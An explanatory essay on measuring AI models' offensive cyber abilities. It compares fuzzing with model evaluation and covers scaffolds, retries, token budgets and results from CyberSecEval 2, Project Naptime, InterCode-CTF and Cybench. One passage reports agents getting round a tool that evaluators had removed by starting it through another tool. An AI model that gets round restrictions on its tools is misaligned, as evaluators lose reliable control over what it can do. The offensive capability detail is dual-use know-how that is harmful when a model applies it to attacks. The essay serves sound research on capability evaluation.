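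Discoveries come in bursts partly because coverage-guided fuzzers use an input that happens to get past an obstacle as the starting point for many others. OSS-Fuzz also gives more computing power to campaigns that are reaching new code, which makes the bursts steeper and the quiet periods flatter. Some bugs occur so often that they block the fuzzer from testing the code behind them. This was true of about 11% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for it. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these bugs, compared with four days for others, and each fix could let the fuzzer find a new batch of bugs.

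The study does not separate these causes from ordinary changes to the software, so some bursts may consist of new mistakes. Still, a month in which fuzzing finds few bugs is weak evidence that the next month will be the same.

Ding and Le Goues also found that OSS-Fuzz detected bugs a median of five days after developers introduced them. That median includes only bugs that OSS-Fuzz eventually found, so a flaw it cannot detect could stay in the code for ten years without affecting the figure.

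Fuzzing was slow to find even the most common type of bug in the study. Timeouts, where a program takes far too long to respond, accounted for more than 4,000 reports. Excluding those that were hard to reproduce, they took a median of 32 days to detect. Ding and Le Goues suggest this is because running the same loop a million times reaches no new code, so the fuzzer gets little feedback to guide it towards slow inputs. Specialised fuzzers that favour long runs can find such bugs faster.

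### Why flaws in GStreamer survived seven years of fuzzing

GStreamer is a multimedia framework that comes with a popular Linux desktop. On Ubuntu, it runs when someone opens a video and even when the computer makes thumbnails for a folder. In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it, several of them high-risk, although OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years.

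GitHub attributes their survival mainly to poor coverage. A fuzzer needs a driver, a small program that passes its inputs to a chosen part of the software, like the one Böck had to write for Heartbleed. GStreamer had only two drivers, which together reached about 19% of its code. OpenSSL had 139, and the fuzzers for the compression library bzip2 covered 93% of its code. GitHub does not trace each of the 29 flaws to untested code, but because the fuzzers could not reach about four-fifths of GStreamer, a few new drivers would probably have helped much more than extra machines or another seven years of fuzzing.

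Bugs also went unfound because, according to GitHub, many developers enrol a project in OSS-Fuzz, assume that Google is now protecting it and stop paying attention. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz is not testing them at all.

Other long-running campaigns missed bugs for different reasons. Poppler, the library that Ubuntu's document viewer uses to display PDFs, had 16 drivers and about 60% coverage, which is better than average. But the viewer also came with a library that OSS-Fuzz did not test, for an older document format called DjVu. A critical flaw in that library let an attacker take over a computer if the user opened a malicious file. Exiv2 had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years when researchers reported further vulnerabilities. GitHub's explanation is that people who fuzz media software concentrate on the code that reads files and neglect the code that writes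 them.

A campaign can also cover a smaller share of its target as the target grows. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, Shirai and colleagues found that the number of lines the fuzzers ran stayed almost constant while developers kept adding code, so the tested share steadily declined. They also cite research that attributed 61.7% of the obstacles that stall coverage to the driver's design.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that a fuzzer has found every bug either. GitHub describes a function that ran 1,910 times without failing, although one value would have made it divide by zero. The function had no new code left to reach, so a fuzzer that rewards only new code had nothing to guide it toward that value. A fuzzer that also rewarded new values would have had a better chance of finding it.

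The clearest way to test whether a program is running out of bugs is to try another tool on it. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes running several fuzzers for 24 hours each on GCC, a widely used compiler. The fuzzers Fuzz4All and Kitten found new failures more slowly as the run went on, with Fuzz4All levelling off early and Kitten slowing down later. FunFuzz, which uses a language model, kept finding new failures to the end, including many that neither Fuzz4All nor Kitten had found. FunFuzz's own developers ran the comparison, and they counted distinct crash signatures, which may overstate the number of separate bugs. Even so, Fuzz4All levelled off while GCC still had many failures left to find.

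A plateau can therefore mean that the fuzzer has found all it can, even though bugs remain. The curve looks the same as it would if no bugs were left. For the same reason, a levelled-off score is not enough to put an upper bound on what an AI model can do. Fuzzing experts can at least check how much code they reached. The 19% figure for GStreamer was public, so anyone could have seen that most of the program was still untested.

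## Where the comparison between fuzzing and AI models holds and where it fails

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected companies and open-source developers got access at first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), the technical post published with the announcement, compares such models to fuzzers. When organisations first ran fuzzers at scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find more vulnerabilities, and attackers did. Fuzzers later became an important tool for defenders, and Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models "eventually". They warn that attackers could gain more than defenders in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

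A month earlier, Mozilla had used the comparison differently, to explain how more than 100 bugs in its Firefox browser had survived decades of testing before an older Anthropic model found them. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* called the discovery "analogous to the early days of fuzzing" and predicted a large backlog of newly discoverable bugs in other widely used software.

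Zalewski, who wrote AFL, accepts only part of the comparison. In the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), he refused to call language models "the same as fuzzing" and described them as a fundamental shift. But he said that so far he had seen them find familiar kinds of flaws by scaling up familiar methods.

### Hidden ability or unused tool

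Anthropic and Mozilla both compare the model to the fuzzer, as a new tool for finding flaws in other people's software. On this reading, a technique can exist for years without much effect until someone packages it and runs it on enough code. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, takes roughly this view of Mythos Preview. The model found thousands of flaws that earlier models had missed, but Chauvin thinks this was largely because earlier models "had not been given the chance", since nobody had searched most of that code with a model before.

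The comparison can also treat the model as the program being tested. A simple scaffold then exposes the model's undiscovered skill, much as a fuzzer exposes a bug. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek comes close to this view in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), writing that a leading model already understands certain weaknesses in web software "latently" and is "waiting for somebody to ask".

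Only the hidden-ability reading implies that tests understate what a model can do. Suppose evaluators correctly report that a model solves 60% of a set of security puzzles. A year later, someone runs the model on a thousand neglected programs and finds 5,000 flaws. Many more flaws are now known, but the model's elicitation gap could still be zero.

A third possibility is that the newer models are more capable. Mozilla wrote in April 2026 that computers had been "completely incapable" of this kind of reasoning a few months earlier (quoted in LWN's *Firefox*). When OpenAI's o3 found a flaw in the Linux kernel, the researcher Sean Heelan, who describes the search in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, also credited a leap in the model's ability to reason about code. Anthropic's own account suggests the same, because Mythos Preview found more than its predecessor in the same simple scaffold.

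Carlini and colleagues also say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in these skills, and that the skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That does not make the skills latent in the sense used here, because training can produce an ability that nobody aimed for, and the first good test may measure it correctly.

Attempts to repeat the results provide some evidence that the improvement didn't come from better models alone. Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* and noted that the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, public models. But replication has the same weakness that Zalewski saw in the rediscovery of Heartbleed. Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of Anthropic's post, had said in an earlier podcast that knowing there is something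 to find is a very big hint (Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026)), so a fair test would give the older model the whole program and no hint.

### Whether defenders gain in the end

Anthropic's optimism about defenders depends on the unused-tool reading. If the danger comes from flaws in software, developers can fix them, leaving fewer for attackers to find. Fixing software doesn't remove an ability hidden in a model, although it may reduce the number of targets.

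Chauvin describes how the advantage could move from attackers to defenders. An attacker can use only the flaws that defenders have not also found. If attackers and defenders search independently and each find 1% of the flaws in a program, the attackers can still use 99% of what they found. If cheap AI searches let defenders find 80% of the flaws, the attackers can use only 20% of what they found, and probably less if both sides use the same model, because they would then tend to find the same flaws. Chauvin thinks fuzzing never reached that point because it took too much labour to set up for each program.

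It is unclear how close defenders are to 80%. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and techniques, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. Carlini is less confident that the flaws will run out. He argues that fuzzers search for a restricted class of bugs, whereas each better model can search for more kinds, so the remaining work grows again.

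Finding a flaw is also easier than fixing one. Zalewski pointed out that someone searching for flaws can be happy if half of the reported ones are real, but nobody would deploy patches that work 90% of the time. Schneier (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expects defence to win "eventually, probably", mainly in phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch and verify. He thinks cars, electrical transformers and older banking systems may face a few years of constant hacks first.

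### Differences that affect what tests can show

A model may solve a task on one run and fail on the next. Fuzzing results also vary between runs because the fuzzer's search is random, although the flaw itself is a fixed fact about the program's code. *SoK* found that fuzzing researchers repeat their experiments three to 20 times for this reason, but often skip the statistical tests that would show whether that was enough. Carlini's team ran a model about 20 times at each starting point in a collection of open-source programs, and from some starting points it found a bug only twice. Two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 32%.

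Model evaluation still differs from fuzzing because a model's results vary randomly between attempts. An input that crashes a program will usually crash it again, so one crash is enough to show that the flaw exists. One success by a model shows only that its success rate is above zero, so an evaluator who wants to describe the ability has to estimate that rate.

Models also change faster than the programs that fuzzers test. Developers usually change a program piece by piece, and testers can return to the old code for decades, but AI companies replace their leading models every few months. Carlini said he could probably find more bugs by building a better scaffold, but a new model would come out before he finished. An ability could therefore stay hidden in an old model because everyone had switched to newer ones.

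Rapid replacement also makes improvements hard to attribute. According to *In the last 3-4 months, AI models have made an immense jump*, people in 2025 typically asked a chatbot to report the bugs in a file and mostly got unusable reports, whereas newer agents can test and improve their own work. Both the models and the way people used them had changed, so separating the two effects would require running the 2025 models in the 2026 scaffolds.

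The most serious difference is that a vendor can patch a flaw, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Some devices never get updates, though, and Ptacek notes that patching others means driving to them and pressing a button. Chauvin adds that a published patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, which leaves anyone slow to install it more exposed than before. A company that keeps its weights private can also do something like patching by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

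A developer has no such remedy once it has published a model's weights. Anyone who later invents a better scaffold can apply it to the old model, so testing before publication would have to account for tools that do not exist yet. Ptacek expects Chinese models with downloadable weights to match the current leaders within nine months. Software vendors never had to predict every future fuzzer, because they could respond to what each one found.

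Finally, the comparison fails because AI developers can train later models to do what scaffolds once did for earlier ones, whereas a program does not learn to fuzz itself. When Carlini started building a scaffold in November 2024, he had to restrict the model to six files and three commands to get sensible results. By March 2026, newer models were trying to run jobs in the background while they read code, and the old scaffold hindered them. Quoting from memory, he also said that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 40% on a science benchmark in the original scaffold and about 92% in a general-purpose coding agent. If those figures are right, an outdated scaffold can hide more than half of what a model can do.

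Weak models may also gain little from scaffolds, because they struggle to use them. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, found that smaller models had trouble chaining together the steps their scaffold required. Elaborate scaffolds might therefore most help models of intermediate ability, which can use the tools but still need help organising the work. A researcher at a large vendor disagreed that strong models will outgrow special tools, telling Ptacek that the future still belongs to people who can combine agents with formal methods and program analysis.

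### Expectations that evidence could refute

If a model resembles a fuzzed program, a simple scaffold should produce a sudden jump in its score, especially where an automatic check exists. An agent with such a check can try many times and keep what works, much as a fuzzer does. Neil Madden made a similar argument about Mythos Preview in *Mythos and its impact on security*, according to a summary by zabuqasem. Madden expects language models to do best on memory errors, which a detector can confirm, and worse on subtle flaws in a program's logic.

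The Firefox bugs are a partial counterexample, since they included logic errors that fuzzers had missed. Carlini's team also had no perfect check when it found flaws in web publishing software. It used a second copy of the model to test each report, and a person reviewed the results. If models become good at evaluating their own work, automatic checks will matter less.

The fuzzing record also suggests that scores should level off within one setup and then jump with the next. In a small example from Glazunov and Brand's experiments, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on a set of memory-corruption puzzles with one attempt and no scaffold. Its score rose to 0.32 with ten attempts and was still 0.32 with 20. In a scaffold that let it run and inspect the program, the same model reached 0.55 in 20 attempts. Some of that gain came from the tools, but 0.32 was clearly not the most that a user could get from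 the model.

Fuzzing has made further sudden gains since AI arrived. Google (2024) used language models to write new drivers for OSS-Fuzz, which reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. The drivers exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, including one in OpenSSL that was probably two decades old. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports a similar experience from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Running an existing fuzzer on more machines was not enough, so the team added AI agents to build structured inputs that random changes could not produce, and the resulting system helped them win.

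The comparison with fuzzing is useful only if it can turn out to be wrong. Each expectation below comes with a test and a result that would count against it:

| Expectation | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models have hidden ability that a simple scaffold exposes | Add the scaffold to an existing model and repeat the same tasks | The score barely moves |
| Older models could have found many of the flaws credited to newer ones | Run the older models on the same code with the same budget and no hints | They find few of those flaws |
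| Jumps are largest where an automatic check exists | Compare the scaffold's benefit on tasks with and without a check | The benefit is as large without one |
| Scores flatten within one setup | Keep doubling the attempts or the token budget | Each doubling adds more solved tasks than the last |
| The next scaffold brings a new jump | After the score levels off, put the same model in a different scaffold | Several independently built scaffolds level off at about the same score |
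| Later models need a given scaffold less | Measure that scaffold's benefit on successive models | The benefit stays the same or grows |
| Old flaws become scarcer as developers fix them | Run each new model on code that earlier models have already searched | Each new model finds as many severe old flaws as the last |

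## What a simple scaffold adds to a model

A model can do well on questions about hacking and still fail at hacking tasks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of multiple-choice questions about capture-the-flag techniques but solved only 19.5% of actual tasks. Part of the difference is that picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing one. But GPT-4o's success rate rose to 36.5% when it could look up relevant notes while it worked, so this simple addition fixed some of its failures.

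### The failure that each part removes

The simplest part of a scaffold is letting the model write out its reasoning. A language model writes one token at a time and can build on what it has already written. If a test allows only the final answer, the model has to get a long calculation right without writing down any steps. Glazunov and Brand found that encouraging models to explain themselves at length consistently made their answers more accurate.

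A model can correct near misses when it sees the results of its actions. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) point out in *InterCode* that when a model has to write a program in one go, even a typo can ruin it, and the model can't recover. Their framework runs each command the model issues and returns the output, so the model can read the error message and try something else.

Tools handle tasks that language models do badly and ordinary software does well, such as exact arithmetic. They also let the model look up facts it would otherwise have to guess, such as what a program's memory contains at a given moment.

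An automatic check tells the agent whether it has succeeded. Without one, the agent may stop early with a wrong answer, or a person has to read every attempt. Fuzzing had the same review problem when it produced more crashes than engineers could examine.

Repeated attempts make it less likely that bad luck hides a capability. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the network of government evaluators that wrote the NAAIMES guide. The evaluators gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles. One model had mixed results on 45 of the puzzles, and the other on 39. With only one attempt per puzzle, the evaluators would have misjudged the models on many of these.

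Starting a new run also helps when a model has settled on a wrong idea. Glazunov and Brand hoped that their agent would weigh several hypotheses within one run, but it did this very inefficiently, so they used separate runs.

However, retrying is only useful if failed attempts have little consequence. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a program copied to an attacker's own machine, where they can attack it as often as they like, with a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses. A pass@k score may therefore overstate how well an agent would do against a live system with working defences.

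### Meta's test and its conclusion

In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests measured whether a model could exploit software flaws. A generator wrote small programs, each with a planted flaw, and the model had to supply an input that would exploit it. Most of the programs were new and random, so a model could not have memorised their answers. The generator also produced a working solution for each program it wrote, so every generated task was solvable.

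One group of tests covered buffer overflows, in which input spills past the memory set aside for it. These were the most common fault in the 1988 Unix tests. A model earned half a point for causing an overflow and a full point if the overflow also changed a particular value as required.

According to Glazunov and Brand, the model received the program's whole source file and had to reply with only the answer. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a mistake. Bhatt and colleagues queried each model several times but averaged the scores, so one success among many failures raised the result only slightly.

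Most models scored zero on the buffer-overflow tests. Most also scored zero on a set of database attacks, where GPT-4 did best with 20%. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "have a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their present states". But they noticed that models with better general coding skills scored higher, and thought scores might rise as those skills improved.

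The scores were sound for the format Meta tested, but the conclusion about disruption went beyond them. It was a prediction about what people could do with these models, and attackers did not have to use Meta's format.

### Project Naptime

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand gave some of the same tests to some of the same models. They worked for Project Zero, a Google team that searches for security flaws, and had been building a scaffold called Naptime since mid-2023.

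They first repeated Meta's format to check that they got similar scores, and then allowed ten or twenty attempts. Next they put the models in the scaffold, where a model could reason in writing, read the code in pieces, do calculations and watch the program run. The scaffold checked each submitted answer automatically, and each attempt could last up to 16 steps. These are the buffer-overflow scores, where 1.00 is full marks:

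| Setup | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Plain, ten attempts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Plain, twenty attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Scaffold, one attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Scaffold, ten attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Scaffold, twenty attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

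Twenty plain attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20, but every success in the plain runs earned only half a point. A score of 0.20 therefore means the model got half credit on about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none.

Half credit required little more than an input of roughly the right length, which a model could produce by luck. A single-attempt score of 0.02 means half credit about 4% of the time. Twenty independent attempts would then succeed at least once with probability

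1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

which gives a score of 0.28. The measured 0.20 is somewhat lower, as one would expect if some tasks were harder to hit by luck than others. Glazunov and Brand expected the plain approach to level off at around 0.50, or half credit on everything, however many attempts they allowed.

With the scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. Retrying helped much more than it had without the scaffold because each attempt had a good chance of producing a complete solution. The headline claim for Naptime was an improvement of up to 20 times, from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00, but this compares an average single attempt with the best of ten or more. The improvement is about 35 times when both sides get one attempt and five times when both get twenty.

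GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the scaffold, scoring 0.21 with twenty scaffolded attempts and 0.19 with twenty plain ones. It had the same tools as GPT-4 Turbo, so the tools alone could not have solved the tasks. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement must have depended on something GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked, whether that was knowledge of the flaws or the skill to use the tools.

Another result in the same study makes it doubtful that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not do the tasks at all. Meta's instructions did not include the fact that the model had to exploit a flaw, and Glazunov and Brand had left them that way. When they added one sentence stating this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score for twenty scaffolded attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report testing it. Its score of 0.21 is therefore only a lower bound on its ability, even in a good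 scaffold.

The plain test also misranked the models, so anyone using its scores to decide which model needed safeguards would have picked the wrong one. With twenty plain attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers varied more and hit the half-credit range more often. With the scaffold, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99.

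### When the scaffold and the retries only work together

Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's "advanced memory corruption" tests, where the model has to make a program crash. They changed two things about the tests themselves. They added AddressSanitizer, the memory-error detector that Böck used on Heartbleed. They also removed an unintended shortcut that had made a number of the tasks much easier. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the corrected tasks were:

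| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain, one attempt, no detector | 0.12 |
| Plain, one attempt, with detector | 0.26 |
| Plain, twenty attempts, with detector | 0.32 |
| Scaffold, one attempt | 0.32 |
| Scaffold, twenty attempts | 0.55 |

The detector alone more than doubled the score, without giving the model any help. The earlier check had simply missed many of its successes.

Neither the scaffold nor repeated attempts helped Gemini 1.5 Pro much on their own. On a single attempt, it scored 0.22 with the scaffold and 0.27 without it. Given twenty attempts, it scored 0.58 with the scaffold but only 0.32 without it. An evaluator who tried the scaffold only once per task would have concluded that it didn't help.

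One likely reason is that the scaffold gives a model more ways to fail, since a mistake at any step can ruin the attempt, but over twenty attempts, some will succeed.

The score of 0.58 still understated what Gemini 1.5 Pro could do. In a trial on the uncorrected tasks, raising the limit from 16 steps to 32 improved its score for twenty attempts from 0.60 to 0.76.

Project Naptime introduced reasoning, feedback and tools together, so its results cannot show which mattered most. They are also weak evidence about real attacks, because every test program contained a flaw and the model always knew how to feed input to it, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look. Bhatt and colleagues had written that a model able to solve such tests reliably would represent "a significant breakthrough". Within two months GPT-4 Turbo had full marks on one group of them, but Glazunov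 and Brand still described its work as "rather basic" research. Meta's test had badly underestimated how well the models could score, but Bhatt and colleagues may have been right that the models of early 2024 would not disrupt cybersecurity.

### From 29% to 95% on high-school puzzles

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. It runs on Yang and colleagues' framework, so a model can always issue commands and see the results. GPT-4 solved 40 of the puzzles in the original 2023 study.

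In March 2024 a team at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 challenges, or about 30%. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that the largest Gemini model only marginally outperformed Lemur-70B-Chat, an open-source model. Google's report, *Gemini* (2023), says that the larger Gemini models could solve various entry-level challenges with a command line but struggled with anything that needed longer exploration and planning. Later in 2024 a group using EnIGMA, a scaffold that gave models specially designed interactive tools, solved 72 of 100.

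In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that a simple agent solved 81 of 85 hacking challenges (95%). The original agent remembered only its last five steps and saw only the first 500 characters of any output. The researchers, from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave it its full history and longer outputs. They also installed common security software, had the model write down a thought before each action and make a plan partway through, and allowed 30 turns and five attempts. The score rose steadily over several weeks of such changes. They concluded that earlier studies had not drawn out the models' full abilities.

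The four percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the studies counted different tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two needed the model to see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched the website it came from. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in both the 2023 study and Palisade's run of a basic agent, which is 40% of 100 but 47% of 85. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 excluded tasks, its score on the remaining 85 would be 85%, and Palisade's lead would shrink from 23 percentage points to ten.

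Some of the rise from 29% to 95% also came from better models. Palisade's best agent used GPT-4o for most of its work and o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model trained to reason at length, for planning. In the basic agent, o1-preview solved 49 tasks in one attempt and GPT-4o solved 26.

The fairest comparison uses GPT-4o throughout. It solved:

- 26 of 85 tasks (31%) with one attempt in the basic agent
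- 43 (51%) with ten attempts in the basic agent
- 79 (93%) with five attempts in the improved agent, when it also did the planning.

Retries added 17 tasks, and the better scaffold added another 36 with half as many attempts. This is a very large elicitation gap for a model that anyone could use at the time. However, the improved agent also had more software installed, and any gain from that software may not reflect latent ability.

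### What Palisade's ablation shows

In an ablation study, researchers remove or change one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. Turtayev and colleagues did this with their best agent:

| Change | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No additional software installed | 78 |
| Each command limited to 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
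| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| The original, less reliable way of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Most of the changes reduced the number of tasks solved by two to four, which could be chance. Using a weaker model caused the largest drop, as one might expect. The second-largest drop, of eight tasks, is more surprising because it came from removing a feature of the improved agent that had nothing to do with security. That feature forces the model's output into a fixed format so that the computer can always identify the command.

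No single part accounts for the improvement over the basic agent. The parts probably overlap. An agent without a particular program can often write a short script that does the same job, and an agent with five attempts can waste one and still succeed. Removing one part at a time therefore tends to make each look less important than it would if the others were missing too.

The table also leaves out some of the most likely explanations. Turtayev and colleagues considered the written thoughts their most important improvement, but they did not test the final agent without them. They also did not test it with the five-step memory restored or with the retries removed. A much more elaborate design that explored several branches of a solution at once did not beat the simpler one.

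### Had the models seen the answers?

Turtayev and colleagues were suspicious of their own result because the puzzles and many of their solutions had been public for years, and an agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted made-up flags for unrelated tasks when it was stuck. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, and it got nine right. Seven took only a turn or two, which the researchers took as a sign that those tasks were easy, but the other two took longer. In a separate run, an agent working on one puzzle used a website address from a different puzzle.

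The researchers concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini. They still believed the scaffold's improvements were real.

The paper's figures mostly support this. If all nine guessed tasks were among the 81 that the best agent solved, removing them leaves 72 out of 76, which is still 95%. GPT-4o had the same training data in the basic agent, but solved only 26 tasks there in one attempt. The experiment would not detect vaguer memories, though. A model that has partly memorized a published solution may be unable to state the flag but could still use the memory to choose its next step. A scaffold with more turns would give it more chances to do so.

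### Controlled comparisons since 2024

Later studies have held the model fixed and changed only the scaffold. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) tested an agent that solved 73% of InterCode-CTF. With a basic command line instead of its interactive environment, it solved 61%. Without its store of reference notes, it solved 14 fewer tasks. The notes contained knowledge from outside the model, so not all of the improvement they produced came from latent ability.

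Wei and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with little money. Using eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, and no help from people or stronger models, they raised one openly available model's score on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks by more than 40% relative to the baseline. Some of the methods they compared went beyond changing the scaffold by retraining the model on its own successes. More attempts and more turns both helped, with diminishing returns.

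Harder tasks show large differences too. Cybench, which Zhang, Perry and colleagues, in *Cybench*, introduced in 2024, consists of 40 tasks from professional competitions. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one mid-level model on 33 of them in five different scaffolds:

- two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each solved 15
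- two minimal scaffolds each solved ten
- a scaffold with a small set of tools and strict limits on cost and turns solved seven.

The best scaffold solved more than twice as many tasks as the weakest. The weakest cost $727 to run and Claude Code cost $5,122, though Codex did as well as Claude Code for $1,713. Four of the scaffolds together solved 17 tasks, which may be due as much to having four attempts as to the differences in design.

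Most of the researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which developed the model and some of the scaffolds. This conflict of interest is less of a concern than usual because the company's own established scaffold ranked last.

*OpenSage* (2026) also reports that its agent's score on CyberGym dropped substantially when the developers replaced the agent's tools with a bare command line. CyberGym tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws in real software. But additions to a scaffold do not always help. In *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), written guidance on how to do the work gave no benefit to an agent that already had good tools.

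### The joint exercise that removed a tool

The government evaluators' joint exercise seems to contradict these results. Seah and colleagues ran two open models on InterCode-CTF and Cybench with two main tools, one for typing commands and one for running Python programs. When they removed one tool at a time, success rates fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The reason is that they removed only the agents' direct access to the tool. Python and the command-line software were both still installed on the computer, and either could start the other. Both models eventually found this out. An agent without the Python tool ran Python from the command line, and an agent without the command-line tool wrote a Python program that issued commands.

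Working around the missing Python tool on InterCode-CTF increased one model's token use about 13-fold and the other's about 120-fold. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, which was generous for these puzzles. With a much lower limit, removing the tool might have appeared to greatly reduce the models' ability.

The Cybench half of the experiment could not have shown much, because the models solved only around a tenth of those tasks even with all their tools. Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests should remove Python completely. Their result shows that models can work around a missing shortcut, but not that they can do without tools. The 2025 comparison on InterCode-CTF suggests that a poorer environment does lower performance when the agent cannot restore the better one.

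### What current models do on these benchmarks

The 2024 scores are now out of date. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later family of models, gives a score of 74 out of 76 on InterCode-CTF with a simple scaffold and repeated attempts. Google had reported 24 out of 81 about a year earlier, and it now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative. The new score reflects both better models and better elicitation, and the report does not separate their effects.

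Cybench stayed difficult for models only slightly longer. When Zhang and colleagues introduced it, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance, and no unguided model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 tasks it was tested on in all ten attempts.

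A scaffold cannot improve on a perfect score, so these benchmarks can no longer show how much ability a poor setup hides in the strongest models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model partly because a leading one would have solved the easier tasks in any scaffold. Harder tests still leave some room for improvement. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym with one attempt per task. In outside tests that included simulated company networks, its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit.

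## How larger token budgets raise measured cyber ability

Raising the token budget is the easiest way to change a test. It takes money but no skill, so any ability it brings out is available to anyone who can pay. For years a larger budget made little difference, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes long before the tokens ran out. Newer models can work usefully for much longer, so a cap that had little effect on results in 2024 can now make a test greatly understate a model's ability.

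### Why a cap fails the longest tasks first

An agent works in steps, and at each step the model reads the record of the run so far before it issues the next command. Evaluators generally count that reading towards the budget. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps the record is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 5 million tokens

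and a budget of 2.5 million would have stopped it at about step 70. A model can also hold only so much text at once, so scaffolds for long runs use context compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes.

Longer tasks need more steps and so more tokens. For 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Tokens grew roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so an hour-long task would need about 18 to 60 times as many as a one-minute task. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These rise faster than the fitted relation, so they are only a loose guide. Individual tasks also vary a great deal.

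A cap therefore lowers results unevenly. Models still get a full attempt at short tasks but automatically fail the longest ones, which matter most for judging whether a model could carry out a whole attack.

Measured ability also depends on how the tester divides the tokens. Fifty million tokens could cover one long attempt or 20 attempts of 2.5 million each. In a long attempt, the agent can explore, fix its mistakes and build on what it has found. Separate attempts reduce the effect of bad luck and wrong first ideas, but if a task needs ten million tokens, none of the 20 can finish it. A high pass@k from short attempts is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do on such tasks.

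### Fifty million tokens per attempt

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular. Each organisation tested models released up to and including November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models performed better with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is usual in the field. Older models also improved, but by less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

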